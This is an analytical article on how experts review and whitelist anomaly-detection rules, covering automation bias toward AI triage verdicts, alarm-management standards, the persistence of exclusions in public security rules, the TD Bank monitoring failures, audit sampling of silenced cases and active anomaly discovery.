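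Ding and colleagues define purity as the share of normal records that a rule does not flag, but their published figures fit a different measure, the share of records matching the rule that are anomalies. For example, one analyst accepted a rule with a purity of 0.055 on the simulated data, provided that only a limited number of normal records needed checking. Under the stated definition, that rule would flag 94.5% of all normal records. The table therefore treats purity as the share of matching records that are anomalies, and calculates numbers of transactions from the published percentages.

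| Rule | Frauds caught, of 82 | Legitimate transactions flagged, of 292 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed rule | 72 | 19 |
| Analyst 1's revision | 69 | 16 |
| Analyst 2's revision | 72 | 17 |
| Analyst 3's revision | 75 | 19 |

Each improvement amounts to two or three transactions. Ding and colleagues scored the rules on the same transactions the analysts were studying, so even these small gains may not carry over to new data. Fraud was also unusually common in this sample. The deployed rule flags 6.5% of legitimate transactions, or 6,500 in every 100,000.

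The analysts also differed in how many false alarms they would accept. When they wrote rules for the card data from scratch, one analyst's rule caught six more frauds than the deployed rule but flagged about 43 more legitimate transactions. Another's caught two more frauds with almost no extra false alarms. The right balance depends on how much a missed fraud costs and how many alerts the team can check.

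In interviews with three analysts, one called the automatic candidate rules the most useful component. The other two thought these were not the best possible rules and were reluctant to trust them over their own. All three valued being able to change a threshold and see the effect at once.

Three participants are enough to show that professionals can use ALARM, and their comments are useful to its designers, but they are too few to show that it saves time. Two of the three were faster with it on their first rule, though if the tool made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance half the time. The disagreement about suggested rules is more informative, because one analyst who refuses them is enough to show that some experts do.

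### Three faults on a loom

In the Capital One study, the experts wrote rules in a single sitting. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* describes an expert who revised rules as faults occurred on a Jacquard loom, an industrial machine that weaves patterned fabric. The data contain about 260,000 events and three faulty episodes.

The loom alternates between weaving and long idle periods, when its electrical readings fall almost to zero. Detectors flag this change as an anomaly, so the researchers wrote a fixed rule, in effect a whitelist entry, that recognises when the machine is idle and suppresses alerts.

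They then compared four detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 97.71% and the others 45.77%, 11.64% and 7.64%, so the last two scored normal weaving above a fault about nine times in ten. A company without labelled faults would not have known which of the four to trust. Combining the four raised the score to 99.08%, and filtering out records on which their scores were inconsistent raised it to 99.46%.

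The gain from 97.71 to 99.46 came entirely from the software, because the researchers calculated both scores before the experts edited any rules. The experts reviewed the rules that a surrogate model had extracted, deleted those that matched known operating conditions or production adjustments, and refined those that made engineering sense. The researchers report that the result fluctuated less in normal operation and recovered previously hidden anomalies, but they give no score for it.

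Two rules remained:

- *Voltage collapse.* The current is above its 99.5th percentile, and the voltage is below 85% of its median.
- *Waveform distortion.* The current is above the same limit, the voltage is not below 85% of its median, and there is some harmonic distortion, meaning that the current departs from a smooth wave.

After the first episode, the expert kept the voltage rule. The second episode showed a new pattern, so the expert added the distortion rule. The third episode required no change to the rules and was the only real test of the finished set, since the expert had already seen the other two faults when writing them.

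A reviewer could still question these rules. Harmonic distortion is rarely exactly zero in a running industrial machine, so together the rules probably flag almost any very high current. The voltage limit then mainly indicates which kind of fault to look for. If the percentile covers the whole stream, about 1,300 events exceed the current limit by definition. The researchers do not report how many were false alarms. Deleting a rule is also risky, because a real fault can begin during a production change.

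### Experts who disagree

Two experts can reach opposite verdicts on the same record without either making a factual mistake. *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation* (Kim, Locke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-month collaboration with a company whose software helps manufacturers track their use of chemicals. The researchers interviewed eight people, including project managers, software managers and environmental scientists.

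In one example, a user enters 1.5 units on each of the first three days of January and then 1.5 units once a week. If the software adds up the entries by week, the first week's total is 4.5 and looks too high. If it spreads each weekly entry over the days, each later day gets 0.3 and looks too low. One expert thought neither was an anomaly, because all that mattered was that each entry was 1.5.

The experts also wanted different displays. Some found daily figures too erratic to act on and preferred a summary, while others needed the detail to find causes. The researchers resolved this by showing monthly, weekly and daily figures side by side, with the monthly ones first.

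Disagreement can also come from an unclear definition. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for a security team. On seven tickets, the assistant drafted "malicious" but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a reference document attached to the alert as evidence about the computer. In other tickets, the network had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts counted blocked attempts as benign. The team could settle such cases in advance by deciding whether a blocked attack needs a response.

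### Haste and deference to an AI verdict

Security teams increasingly give reviewers a suggested verdict with the alert. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (roughly, "An AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), reports that analysts who were told by an AI that something was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts who got no hint. The figure very probably comes from a Microsoft experiment, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

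Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. The first group, of 52 analysts, worked without AI. The second, of 56, saw the AI's verdict and a short justification, and learned that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. The third group got the emails in an order based on the AI's verdicts but did not know this.

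The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each analyst's queue, a "malicious" verdict on a harmless email and a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious one. The table compares the groups with and without the AI's verdicts.

| AI verdict | Wrong answers with AI | Wrong answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", false | 54% | 48% |
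| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", false | 46% | 17% |

The "three times" figure comes from the last row, where 46% is 2.7 times 17%, or about 26 of 56 analysts against 9 of 52. The effect is large, but it is based on one email per analyst. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that analysts simply approved "malicious" verdicts.

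The same trust also saved work, because analysts with AI wrongly flagged about four fewer of the 19 harmless emails in each queue that the AI had correctly cleared. But they also missed an average of 0.29 more malicious emails each, or about one for every 14 false alarms avoided. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed email does.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking emails the AI has cleared, and that the AI should close those emails itself, as Microsoft's product does. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks the AI had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch any if the AI closed those emails. Whitelisting carries a similar risk, because an expert who sees "suggested verdict: expected pattern" beside a condition may approve it without checking it much, and the whitelist then silences every later case.

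In their field study, Kim and colleagues observed that when experts could not explain an anomaly, they asked why the model had flagged it and tended to accept the answer, even if it was only that the value was rare. The model could then learn from the experts' labels as if they were independent judgements. The study is an account of experience and does not measure how often this happened.

Time pressure does not always make people defer more to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The rate of harmful changes was about 7% with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure.

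People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An organisation therefore can't assume its reviewers err in only one direction and should test them with planted mistakes, as Bono did.

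Even an independent reviewer discards some real alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect with assumed figures. If the detectors catch 98.4% of attacks and an analyst recognises 90% of real attacks, reviewing every alert reduces the share of attacks caught to about 88.5% (0.984 × 0.90). With minimal review, 97.1% of attacks are caught, but the probability that a false alarm leads to action rises from 0.7% to 12.6%.

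Some changes to the review screen can reduce over-reliance on the tool's recommendations. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on a wrong recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a proposed rule, this means showing the expert normal records that match it, so that they can see where a bad rule fails.

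The effort needed to reject a rule also affects experts' decisions. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. If approving a rule takes one click and rejecting it requires filling in a form, experts will be more likely to approve. Requiring a short written reason for either verdict removes this difference in effort.

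### How process plants review alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have a more formal version of appraisal called *alarm rationalisation*, in which staff go through every existing or planned alarm and decide whether it should exist. The main standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to ISA, members of its committee led the work on the first version of IEC 62682, and the committee then used that version as the starting point for its 2016 revision of ISA-18.2.

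Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a guide from an equipment maker, gives the main steps:

1. Check that the alarm is valid under the plant's written policy.
2. Work out what happens if nobody responds.
3. Write down the likely cause, how to confirm it and what the operator should do.
4. Write down how long the operator has to respond.
5. Assign a priority and a class, then set the limit at which the alarm sounds.

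The current edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), also has a clause on removing rejected alarms.

The Ericsson scheme would be better if it required steps 2 and 4 as well as a response. An engineer who has to write down what happens if nobody acts may realise that nothing would happen and that the pattern belongs in a monthly report. The time limit also helps the engineer choose between eager and delayed notification, because an alert that arrives after 150 minutes is too late for a fault that needs attention within an hour.

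Plant operators can also *shelve* a nuisance alarm instead of responding to it or whitelisting it. Shelving hides the alarm temporarily, usually with a time limit after which it returns. *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, from the consultancy exida, notes that both standards require control systems to offer this function.

Shelving would be a useful fifth verdict. Suppose engineers spend two weeks replacing antennas on a mast. Handover failures rise and traffic falls, so the vector is [1, −1, −1], the same as for a real fault. Whitelisting the condition would suppress alarms for real faults after the work ends. Shelving the condition for that cell for two weeks stops the needless alarms, and then the rule works again. However, a separate fault during those two weeks would go unnoticed, and exida reports that many companies hesitate to let operators shelve alarms.

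Decisions about rules need protection from casual changes. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next as a common problem in plants, and attributes this to the lack of a procedure for approving changes. Rules could become inconsistent in the same way if each shift edits the thresholds that the previous one approved.

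### What to record with each verdict

A colleague who reads a verdict a year later needs to know what the expert judged, on what evidence and why. For plant alarms, exida recommends recording the cause, the consequence, the corrective action, the time to respond, the priority and the limit. Rules from anomaly detectors also need a record of the data behind them, because the reference statistics change every day.

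The record should list any gaps in the evidence. Antipov points out that an AI investigator without a network log can't determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, so a missing log doesn't show that the program is safe. The same applies to human reviewers. Antipov also recommends checking alerts against the list of changes administrators have agreed to, which for a phone network would include planned maintenance.

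The table shows what an engineer might write when whitelisting busy evenings at the stadium. The details are illustrative.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Failures, uplink and downlink all above 1.5 times this cell's 30-day median |
| Medians on the day of the verdict | 2%, 40 GB, 200 GB |
| Evidence | 25 flagged cases in two months; opened 15; 60 unflagged records also match |
| Outside evidence | All 25 dates are on the stadium's fixture list |
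| Missing evidence | No equipment log for two of the evenings |
| Verdict and scope | Whitelist, for this cell only |
| Reason | Crowds cause the failures, and the cell works normally afterwards |
| If nobody acts | Slow service for about two hours, which ends without a repair |
| Reviewer | Name, date, and whether the reviewer saw a suggested verdict before deciding |
| Disagreement | A second engineer wanted a limit of 10% on failures |
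| Next review | Start of the next football season |

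## Whitelisting expected patterns without hiding real faults

Whitelisting busy evenings at the stadium saves the engineers about 25 needless checks every two months. But if an antenna breaks during a match and traffic stays high, they will not get an alert for that either. Every whitelist entry risks hiding a real fault, and the risk depends on how widely the entry applies and whether anyone reviews it later.

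### What an entry does

In the Ericsson scheme, the detector still flags a whitelisted match evening and the software still matches it to a rule, but the rule's response is empty, so no action follows. Because each case goes through this step, the operator can store and count it.

Security teams often write the exception into the detection rule itself, as an *exclusion*. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give the example of a public rule that raises an alert when somebody deletes certain important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, including those of its antivirus program. Upgrading the antivirus program deletes its tasks and then restores them, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions made by the computer's own account and gave upgrades as the reason in a comment, but the exclusion applies all the time, not only during upgrades.

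A record that meets a rule's exclusion never matches the rule, so the rule produces no list of silenced cases. A team that wants to check its whitelist later should either silence cases after matching, as Ericsson does, or run the rule both with and without the exclusion and send analysts only the matches from the version with it.

### How narrow to make an entry

The engineer has to choose where and when the stadium's whitelist entry applies. The figures below assume a network of 3,000 cells and 25 match evenings of four hours each.

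| Scope of the entry | Cell-hours covered in two months |
|---|---|
| Every cell, at any time | 4,320,000 |
| The stadium's cell, at any time | 1,440 |
| The stadium's cell, on match evenings | 100 |

Whitelisting the pattern for every cell would be a mistake, because crowds aren't the only cause of high traffic with many failures. When a mast breaks down, nearby phones connect to neighbouring masts, and a neighbour can then show the same three high readings as the stadium. The whitelist would hide that clue to the breakdown.

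The entry can also have an upper limit. The second engineer in the earlier example wanted a 10% limit on failures. With that limit, a match evening with 5% failures raises no alarm, but one with 40% does, even though the crowd is there both times.

A narrow entry lets through more false alarms. For example, a concert missing from the fixture list will set off an alarm that takes somebody two minutes to check. With the costs assumed earlier, an entry is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 200 of the cases it silences is a real fault. The engineer cannot establish that from 25 harmless cases, because 25 in a row would turn up about 7% of the time even if one case in ten were a real fault. The justification for the entry therefore comes from the fixture list and what the engineer knows about crowded cells.

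The written reason should be specific enough for a colleague to check. They can compare "crowds cause the failures" with next season's fixtures, but can do nothing with "false positive". The entry also needs an expiry date and an owner, preferably a team, since a person may leave. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend an expiry or review date so that somebody has to decide to keep an entry. If alarms resume on that date, forgetting to renew the entry causes some needless checks, whereas an entry with no date may hide faults for years. An entry tied to a 30-day median also needs periodic review because its meaning can change as the median moves. For a disturbance that will end soon, such as antenna work, shelving is better.

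Expiry dates on whitelist entries create work. Renewing 500 entries once a year at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The dates achieve nothing if the owners renew the entries without reviewing them.

### Whitelisting whatever is common

Isaac and Isaac also describe an option that needs no expert. The operator sets a critical frequency, and the software whitelists every condition with a count above it and gives the rest a default alarm. They reason that a frequent condition may not be an anomaly. They concede that this may not be the most effective way to handle anomalies, but it increases efficiency when experts are scarce.

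The six conditions in the appraisal example, which cover 110 cases, show how whitelisting by frequency can hide a fault. With a critical frequency of 20, the software whitelists two conditions without using any expert time, which silences 65 cases (59%). One is the busy pattern, with 25 cases. The other is [1, −1, −1], high failures with low traffic, which has 40 cases and is probably a fault.

Raising the critical frequency to 30 makes things worse, because the software then whitelists only the fault and the 25 busy evenings still raise alarms. No setting can whitelist the busy evenings without also whitelisting the fault, because the fault is more common. A faulty software version installed on hundreds of masts would also have a high count, so the most widespread faults are the most likely to be whitelisted.

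A condition that is frequent among flagged cases can still be extremely rare compared with normal operation. For example, a condition with 40 cases may be one of the more frequent ones flagged, but 3,000 cells that each report every 15 minutes produce about 17 million records in two months.

The count is better used to choose which conditions an expert should review by hand. Opening 22 cases from each of the two most common conditions, at two minutes a case, would take about an hour and a half, and the engineer would almost certainly notice that one of the conditions is a fault. An operator with no expert time could still use the automatic option, with rules that expire after a few weeks so that a wrongly whitelisted fault is flagged again.

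### Nine years of exclusions in public security rules

The best evidence on what happens to exclusions comes from Sigma, a public collection of hand-written rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Practitioners from many organisations contribute to it, and many security products build on it. The project keeps a dated record of every version of every rule.

Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, compared successive versions of 6,859 rules from Sigma and a similar collection by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once, and more than half of those rules had both gained and lost conditions. Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to label the purpose of each change. By these labels, 30% of the revised Sigma rules and 26% of the revised Splunk rules alternated between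 catching more and raising fewer false alarms. Maintainers changed one Splunk rule about new administrator accounts from alerting on either of two events to requiring both, then changed it back. About 13 months later, they tried a mixture of the two approaches.

Some revisions returned a rule to the structure it had two versions earlier. In Sigma, the median time before such a reversal was 114.5 hours, or just under five days. This median covers only changes that somebody reversed, so it leaves out an exclusion that a maintainer added in 2021 and nobody has touched since. It therefore does not show that maintainers quickly correct rules they have made too narrow.

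Dhananjeyan and Kumaran set out to measure what happens to those. They first checked that they could reproduce the 114.5 hours from Long and Evans's Sigma data, then examined all 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic. For each revision, a program counted the exclusions, the values listed inside them, and the conditions that define what the rule looks for, both before and after the change. It recorded a new exclusion if the number of exclusions or listed values had grown and the number of conditions had not. Revisions that added conditions were left out because a maintainer may extend a rule to a new kind of event and add an exclusion to make the extension usable, and the rule then catches more than before.

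| What the revision did | Number |
|---|---|
| Added an exclusion | 1,642 |
| Withdrew an exclusion | 304 |
| Rewrote exclusions with no net change | 354 |
| Widened the rule and added an exclusion to suit | 73 |
| Left the exclusions alone | 5,861 |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. The ratio is still 4.9 without the 20 days with the most additions. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. In 503 of the 1,642 additions, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, so anyone who checks a revision by looking for new clauses will miss these.

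To find out how long exclusions last, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to allow for the recent ones, whose eventual lifetime nobody knows yet. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exclusion for as long as it has been under observation. Every time a removal occurs, the method multiplies the surviving share by

1 − (exclusions removed at that age / exclusions still under observation at that age).

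If maintainers remove 20 of 1,000 exclusions in the first month, 98% remain. If they remove 10 of the 500 still under observation in the second month, the remaining share falls to 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. In Sigma, 96.6% of exclusions survived one month, 89.9% one year and 86.7% three years. The true figures may be higher, because the program also counted an exclusion as removed when a maintainer withdrew a different one from the same rule.

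One rule's history shows how this happens. The rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that manages snapshots of files. Backup software normally does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions over the years, and 24 were still in force in April 2026. A maintainer had replaced the other three with different spellings of the same exclusions, without reconsidering them. For the first fifteen months every exclusion named a single program, but in October 2022 one revision excluded three whole folders of programs. A comment beside one of the folder exclusions asks organisations that use the rule to list the exact programs they know about. Neither the comment nor that exclusion has changed in three and a half years, and every organisation that copies the rule gets both.

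An exclusion matters more if no other rule covers the same threat, so careful maintainers might revisit those first. Sigma rules carry tags for the attack techniques they detect, and 84 of the 329 techniques have only one rule. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with a backup. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (*p* = 0.49). Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that persistence does not depend on backup coverage, but the smaller group had only eight removals, so the comparison could have missed even a twofold difference in the removal rate.

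### How far to trust the counts

Dhananjeyan checked the program by labelling 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the maintainers' notes. No second person labelled them. For 27 of the 120 (22.5%), the text of the revision was not enough to decide the label. Of the 58 decided revisions that the program had called new exclusions, 48 were correct, a precision of 0.828 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.904). At that precision, about 1,359 of the 1,642 additions are genuine.

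The recall estimate of 0.911 is much less certain, because it assumes that the program missed nothing among the 5,861 revisions that left the exclusions alone. The decided sample included only 13 of those revisions. None was a miss, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 20%, which would mean some 1,200 missed additions and a recall near 0.5. The rate is probably far lower, because the program found no change to the exclusions in those revisions, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

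The maintainers' notes support the program's verdicts. Among added exclusions that could be matched to a single note, 31% of the notes contained words such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3% for unrelated revisions. Some of the program's known errors also bias its results against its main finding. For example, when a maintainer deletes a duplicate spelling, the program records a withdrawn exclusion even though the rule behaves as before.

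Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that detection rules narrow over time, but their data track only exclusions and do not show that Sigma catches less than it used to. In Long and Evans's labels for the same collection, 3,289 revisions widened a rule's coverage and 2,401 reduced its false alarms.

### Why exclusions stay

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted someone to review it. Analysts look at a rule when it raises a useless alert. After a maintainer excludes a pattern, the rule still alerts on everything else and appears healthy, while the excluded cases produce no alerts for anyone to notice.

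They acknowledge that this is an inference from the data. It fits the timing of the removals that did occur, 76% of which came within a year and almost none after two, by which time nobody remembers the decision. Long and Evans's timings fit too, since people hear about false alarms quickly and about missed attacks slowly or never. In Sigma, a revision to reduce false alarms typically came 32 days after the previous one, while a revision to widen coverage came 125 days after.

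Exclusions may also last for other reasons. Removing an exclusion takes more knowledge than adding one, because the maintainer has to know why it is there and whether the software that caused it is still in use. Many exclusions may also last because they are right. An exclusion for harmless backup software, for example, should still be in force three years later. The study observed no organisation's alerts, so it cannot distinguish good exclusions from bad ones that nobody checked.

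The figures also may not apply to rules that software mines from a detector. Sigma's maintainers write rules by hand for many organisations and cannot see what an exclusion silences in any of them. A phone operator runs its own detector and whitelist, so it could find a bad entry more easily if it stores the silenced cases. But operators may not check their entries. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite interviews in which 17 professionals at security service providers described routinely adding exclusions and rarely revisiting them.

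### Which entries to check first

Reviewing every exclusion is impractical when there are thousands, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose prioritizing them for review based only on their text. For the 5,336 excluded values that refer to files or folders, they assessed how much each one covers and how easily an intruder could misuse it.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to misuse | 50.5% | 12.3% |
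| Hard to misuse | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. Review should start with the 657 values (12.3%) that are broad and easy to misuse. At five minutes each, they would take about 55 hours, compared with 445 for the whole list. The 984 values (18.4%) that are narrow and hard to misuse come last, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would leave them alone.

The order is sensible but untested. Nobody has shown that the 12.3% hide more attacks than the rest, and a broad exclusion may be correct in a company where the excluded software runs on every machine. One maintainer in the study had, unprompted, replaced five loosely written exclusions with three exact ones.

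Nobody is trying to exploit a phone operator's whitelist, so the engineers could rank its entries by how closely a real fault would resemble the allowed pattern, rather than by the potential for misuse. An entry that allows the busy pattern on every cell would rank first, because it covers the whole network and a broken neighbouring mast can produce the same pattern. The stadium entry would rank near the end, because it is limited to one cell, match evenings and failure rates below 10%.

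### What TD Bank stopped watching

The clearest documented harm comes from banking. American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering, and large ones use rule-based software that sends alerts to analysts. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank admitted in its October 2024 plea agreements, describes two decisions that worked like very broad whitelist entries.

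One concerned types of transaction. From about 2011, the bank's software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers through the network that US banks use for payrolls and bills, most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024 this left out 14.6 billion transactions, 92% of the total number, worth $18.3 trillion. Much of that was presumably ordinary business. But the bank had not systematically reviewed the decision since 2008, and managers did not act on staff proposals to close the gap in 2012, 2019 and 2020. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the US Treasury bureau that enforces these laws, the bank later looked for documents explaining why it had left out the domestic transfers and found none. (TD Bank admits only the facts in its plea agreements, not everything in this order.)

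The other decision, made around 2011, was to switch off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses. The bank intended to test the rules, adjust their thresholds and switch them on again, but they stayed off until late 2022. From March 2021, a money laundering network deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account at the bank, and the software raised no alert on it. The Department of Justice calculates that one of the switched-off rules would have raised about 161 alerts on that account. The bank first reported the network as suspicious after law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, by which time nearly $120 million had passed through.

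The same rule would have raised 271 alerts on accounts belonging to another network, but it is less certain that these would have changed anything. Branch staff had already reported that network's customers repeatedly. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the short-staffed anti-laundering team tell branches they need not file further reports on particular customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. In effect this whitelisted named customers, nominally with an expiry date. Several branch employees took it to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

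TD Bank's decisions differ from an engineer's verdict on a flagged pattern because nobody had examined the cash deposits and judged them harmless, and keeping costs down was a major motive. For the bank's rules on high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Under a policy like that, rule changes can reduce the number of alerts but never increase it. According to the Department of Justice, the three laundering networks moved a total of more than $670 million through the bank, which agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

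### Checking silenced cases at random

The standard way for banks to find such mistakes is to investigate some transactions that fall just below a rule's threshold and check whether any should have been reported. TD Bank had effectively stopped doing this by the beginning of 2018 and tested only one of its roughly 40 rules over the next five years. FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its software could send to investigators. When the bank's own tests showed that the caps were causing it to miss large numbers of suspicious transactions, it ended the tests and kept the caps. The Department of Justice reports that U.S. Bank had only 32 anti-money-laundering investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

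Whitelisted cases are easier to test than excluded transactions if the software has stored them. The operator draws some at random each month, and an expert judges each one as if it had raised an alarm. If a share *p* of the silenced cases is real, the chance that *n* random cases include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p* when the sample is clean:

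upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The table assumes that the whitelist silences 10,000 cases a month and that a check takes two minutes.

| Cases checked, none real | Upper bound | Real cases possibly missed each month | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 | 2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

A clean sample of 300 therefore does not show that the whitelist is safe, because it could still be hiding as many as about 100 real faults a month. The whitelist is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 200 silenced cases is real, and showing that takes a clean sample of about 600. If one of the 300 cases turns out to be real, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 160 cases a month, and the expert should review the whitelist entry that silenced it.

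The formula assumes that the expert recognises every real fault. If the expert recognises only 80% of them, the bound for 300 cases rises from 1% to about 1.25%. An expert who knows that a case is whitelisted will probably be too lenient, as Bono's analysts were with emails that the AI had wrongly cleared. It is therefore better to mix the sampled cases into the ordinary queue without a label.

A sample from the whole whitelist can also miss a small entry that is entirely wrong. Suppose one entry silences 50 cases a month, all of them real faults. They are 0.5% of the 10,000, so a random sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of including none of them. If the whitelist has 30 entries, the operator could instead draw ten cases from each, which is the same amount of work, and any one of the ten from the bad entry would expose it. Small entries are then over-represented, so the formula no longer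 applies to the whitelist as a whole. It still works for each entry separately, and ten clean cases give an upper bound of 26%.

Samples from several months can be combined if the share of real cases has stayed the same. Ten months with 300 clean checks each give the same 0.1% bound as 100 hours of checking in a single month. A fault that began last week will hardly show in the combined figure, so the operator should also look at each month's sample separately.

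## Deciding what experts review first

A large network can produce more flagged cases than its engineers have time to open. The 39,000 monthly cases in Isaac and Isaac's illustration would take 1,300 hours to review at two minutes each. A team with 100 hours could open only 3,000 of them, about 8%, so it matters which ones the engineers see.

### When reviewing groups saves time

Judging a group takes longer than judging one case, because the engineer has to read the condition, open several examples and write down a verdict. If a group takes ten minutes and a single case takes two, grouping the 39,000 cases saves time only when the groups average more than five cases.

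| Average cases per group | Groups | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,500 | 3,250 |
| 5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 3,900 | 650 |
| 19 | 2,053 | 342 |
| 50 | 780 | 130 |

At these rates Ericsson's 126 conditions, with 19 cases each on average, would take 21 hours to review and the separate cases 80.

Ten minutes is only enough to open four or five examples, though. In the earlier example of 50 cases with 5 faults among them, the engineer had to open 22 to be reasonably sure of seeing a fault. That takes 44 minutes, so grouping would save time only for groups of more than 22 cases. An average Ericsson condition would be too small. Conditions also vary in size, and an engineer can judge one with only one or two cases faster by opening them all.

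Rules save more work in later months, because new cases that match a rule need no review. But until the engineers have judged most of the common conditions, they still need a way to decide which cases to review first.

### Active anomaly discovery

The simplest order is to review the outliers with the highest detector scores first. Active anomaly discovery starts with that order and changes it after every expert verdict. The original 2016 version adjusted a detector made of many simple one-dimensional models. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to an isolation forest, which is built from random cuts of the data.

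Their forest has 100 trees, and they treat every leaf of every tree as a small scorer. A leaf gives a fixed score to the records that land in it and 0 to all others. There are typically 4,000 to 7,000 leaves, and the overall score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ,

where *z*₁ is the first leaf's score for the record and *w*₁ is that leaf's weight. The weights all start equal, and the method then repeats four steps:

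1. Show the expert the highest-scoring record that nobody has labelled.
2. Record the expert's label, "anomaly" or "harmless".
3. Change the weights so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off *q* and harmless cases score below it.
4. Score all the records again.

The cut-off depends on the designer's guess at how common anomalies are. If the guess is 3% of 1,000 records, *q* is the 30th-highest score. Each labelled case has a loss, which measures how far it is on the wrong side:

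- *q* − score, for a confirmed anomaly that scores below *q*
- score − *q*, for a harmless case that scores *q* or more
- 0, for any other case

The new weights are those that minimise

average loss of confirmed anomalies + average loss of harmless cases + λ × (squared distance from equal weights).

Taking two separate averages prevents 100 harmless labels from drowning out two confirmed anomalies. The last term holds the weights near their starting point while there are few labels, and λ shrinks as more arrive. (The full version also adds both averages a second time, using a cut-off that moves with the weights.)

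### One verdict, step by step

Suppose a detector has three scorers, one each for high handover failures, low traffic and high traffic. The cut-off is 0.90.

| | High failures | Low traffic | High traffic | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match evening | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Faulty cell | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Weight before | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | | |
| Weight after | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.49 | | |

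The match evening has the highest score, so the engineer sees it first and labels it harmless. Its loss is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. The software lowers each weight in proportion to the value its scorer gave the match evening. With a step size of 0.2, it subtracts 0.16 from the weight for high failures and 0.18 from the weight for high traffic. It then rescales the three weights so that their squares add up to 1, which raises the weight for low traffic.

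The faulty cell is now at the top of the queue, although nobody has labelled it. But the weight for high failures, which are a sign of real faults, has also fallen, so a fault that shows up only as high failures would now score lower than before.

Das and colleagues argue that the top-ranked case is a good one to ask an expert about, whatever the answer. The expert may find an anomaly, and even a label of "harmless" is informative because anomalies are rare, so the boundary between anomalous and harmless cases runs through the top of the list.

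### What the labels achieved

Das and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, using the datasets' own labels in place of an expert. With 300 labels on thyroid records, it found up to 3.5 times as many anomalies as the same forest without feedback, and the biggest gains came early.

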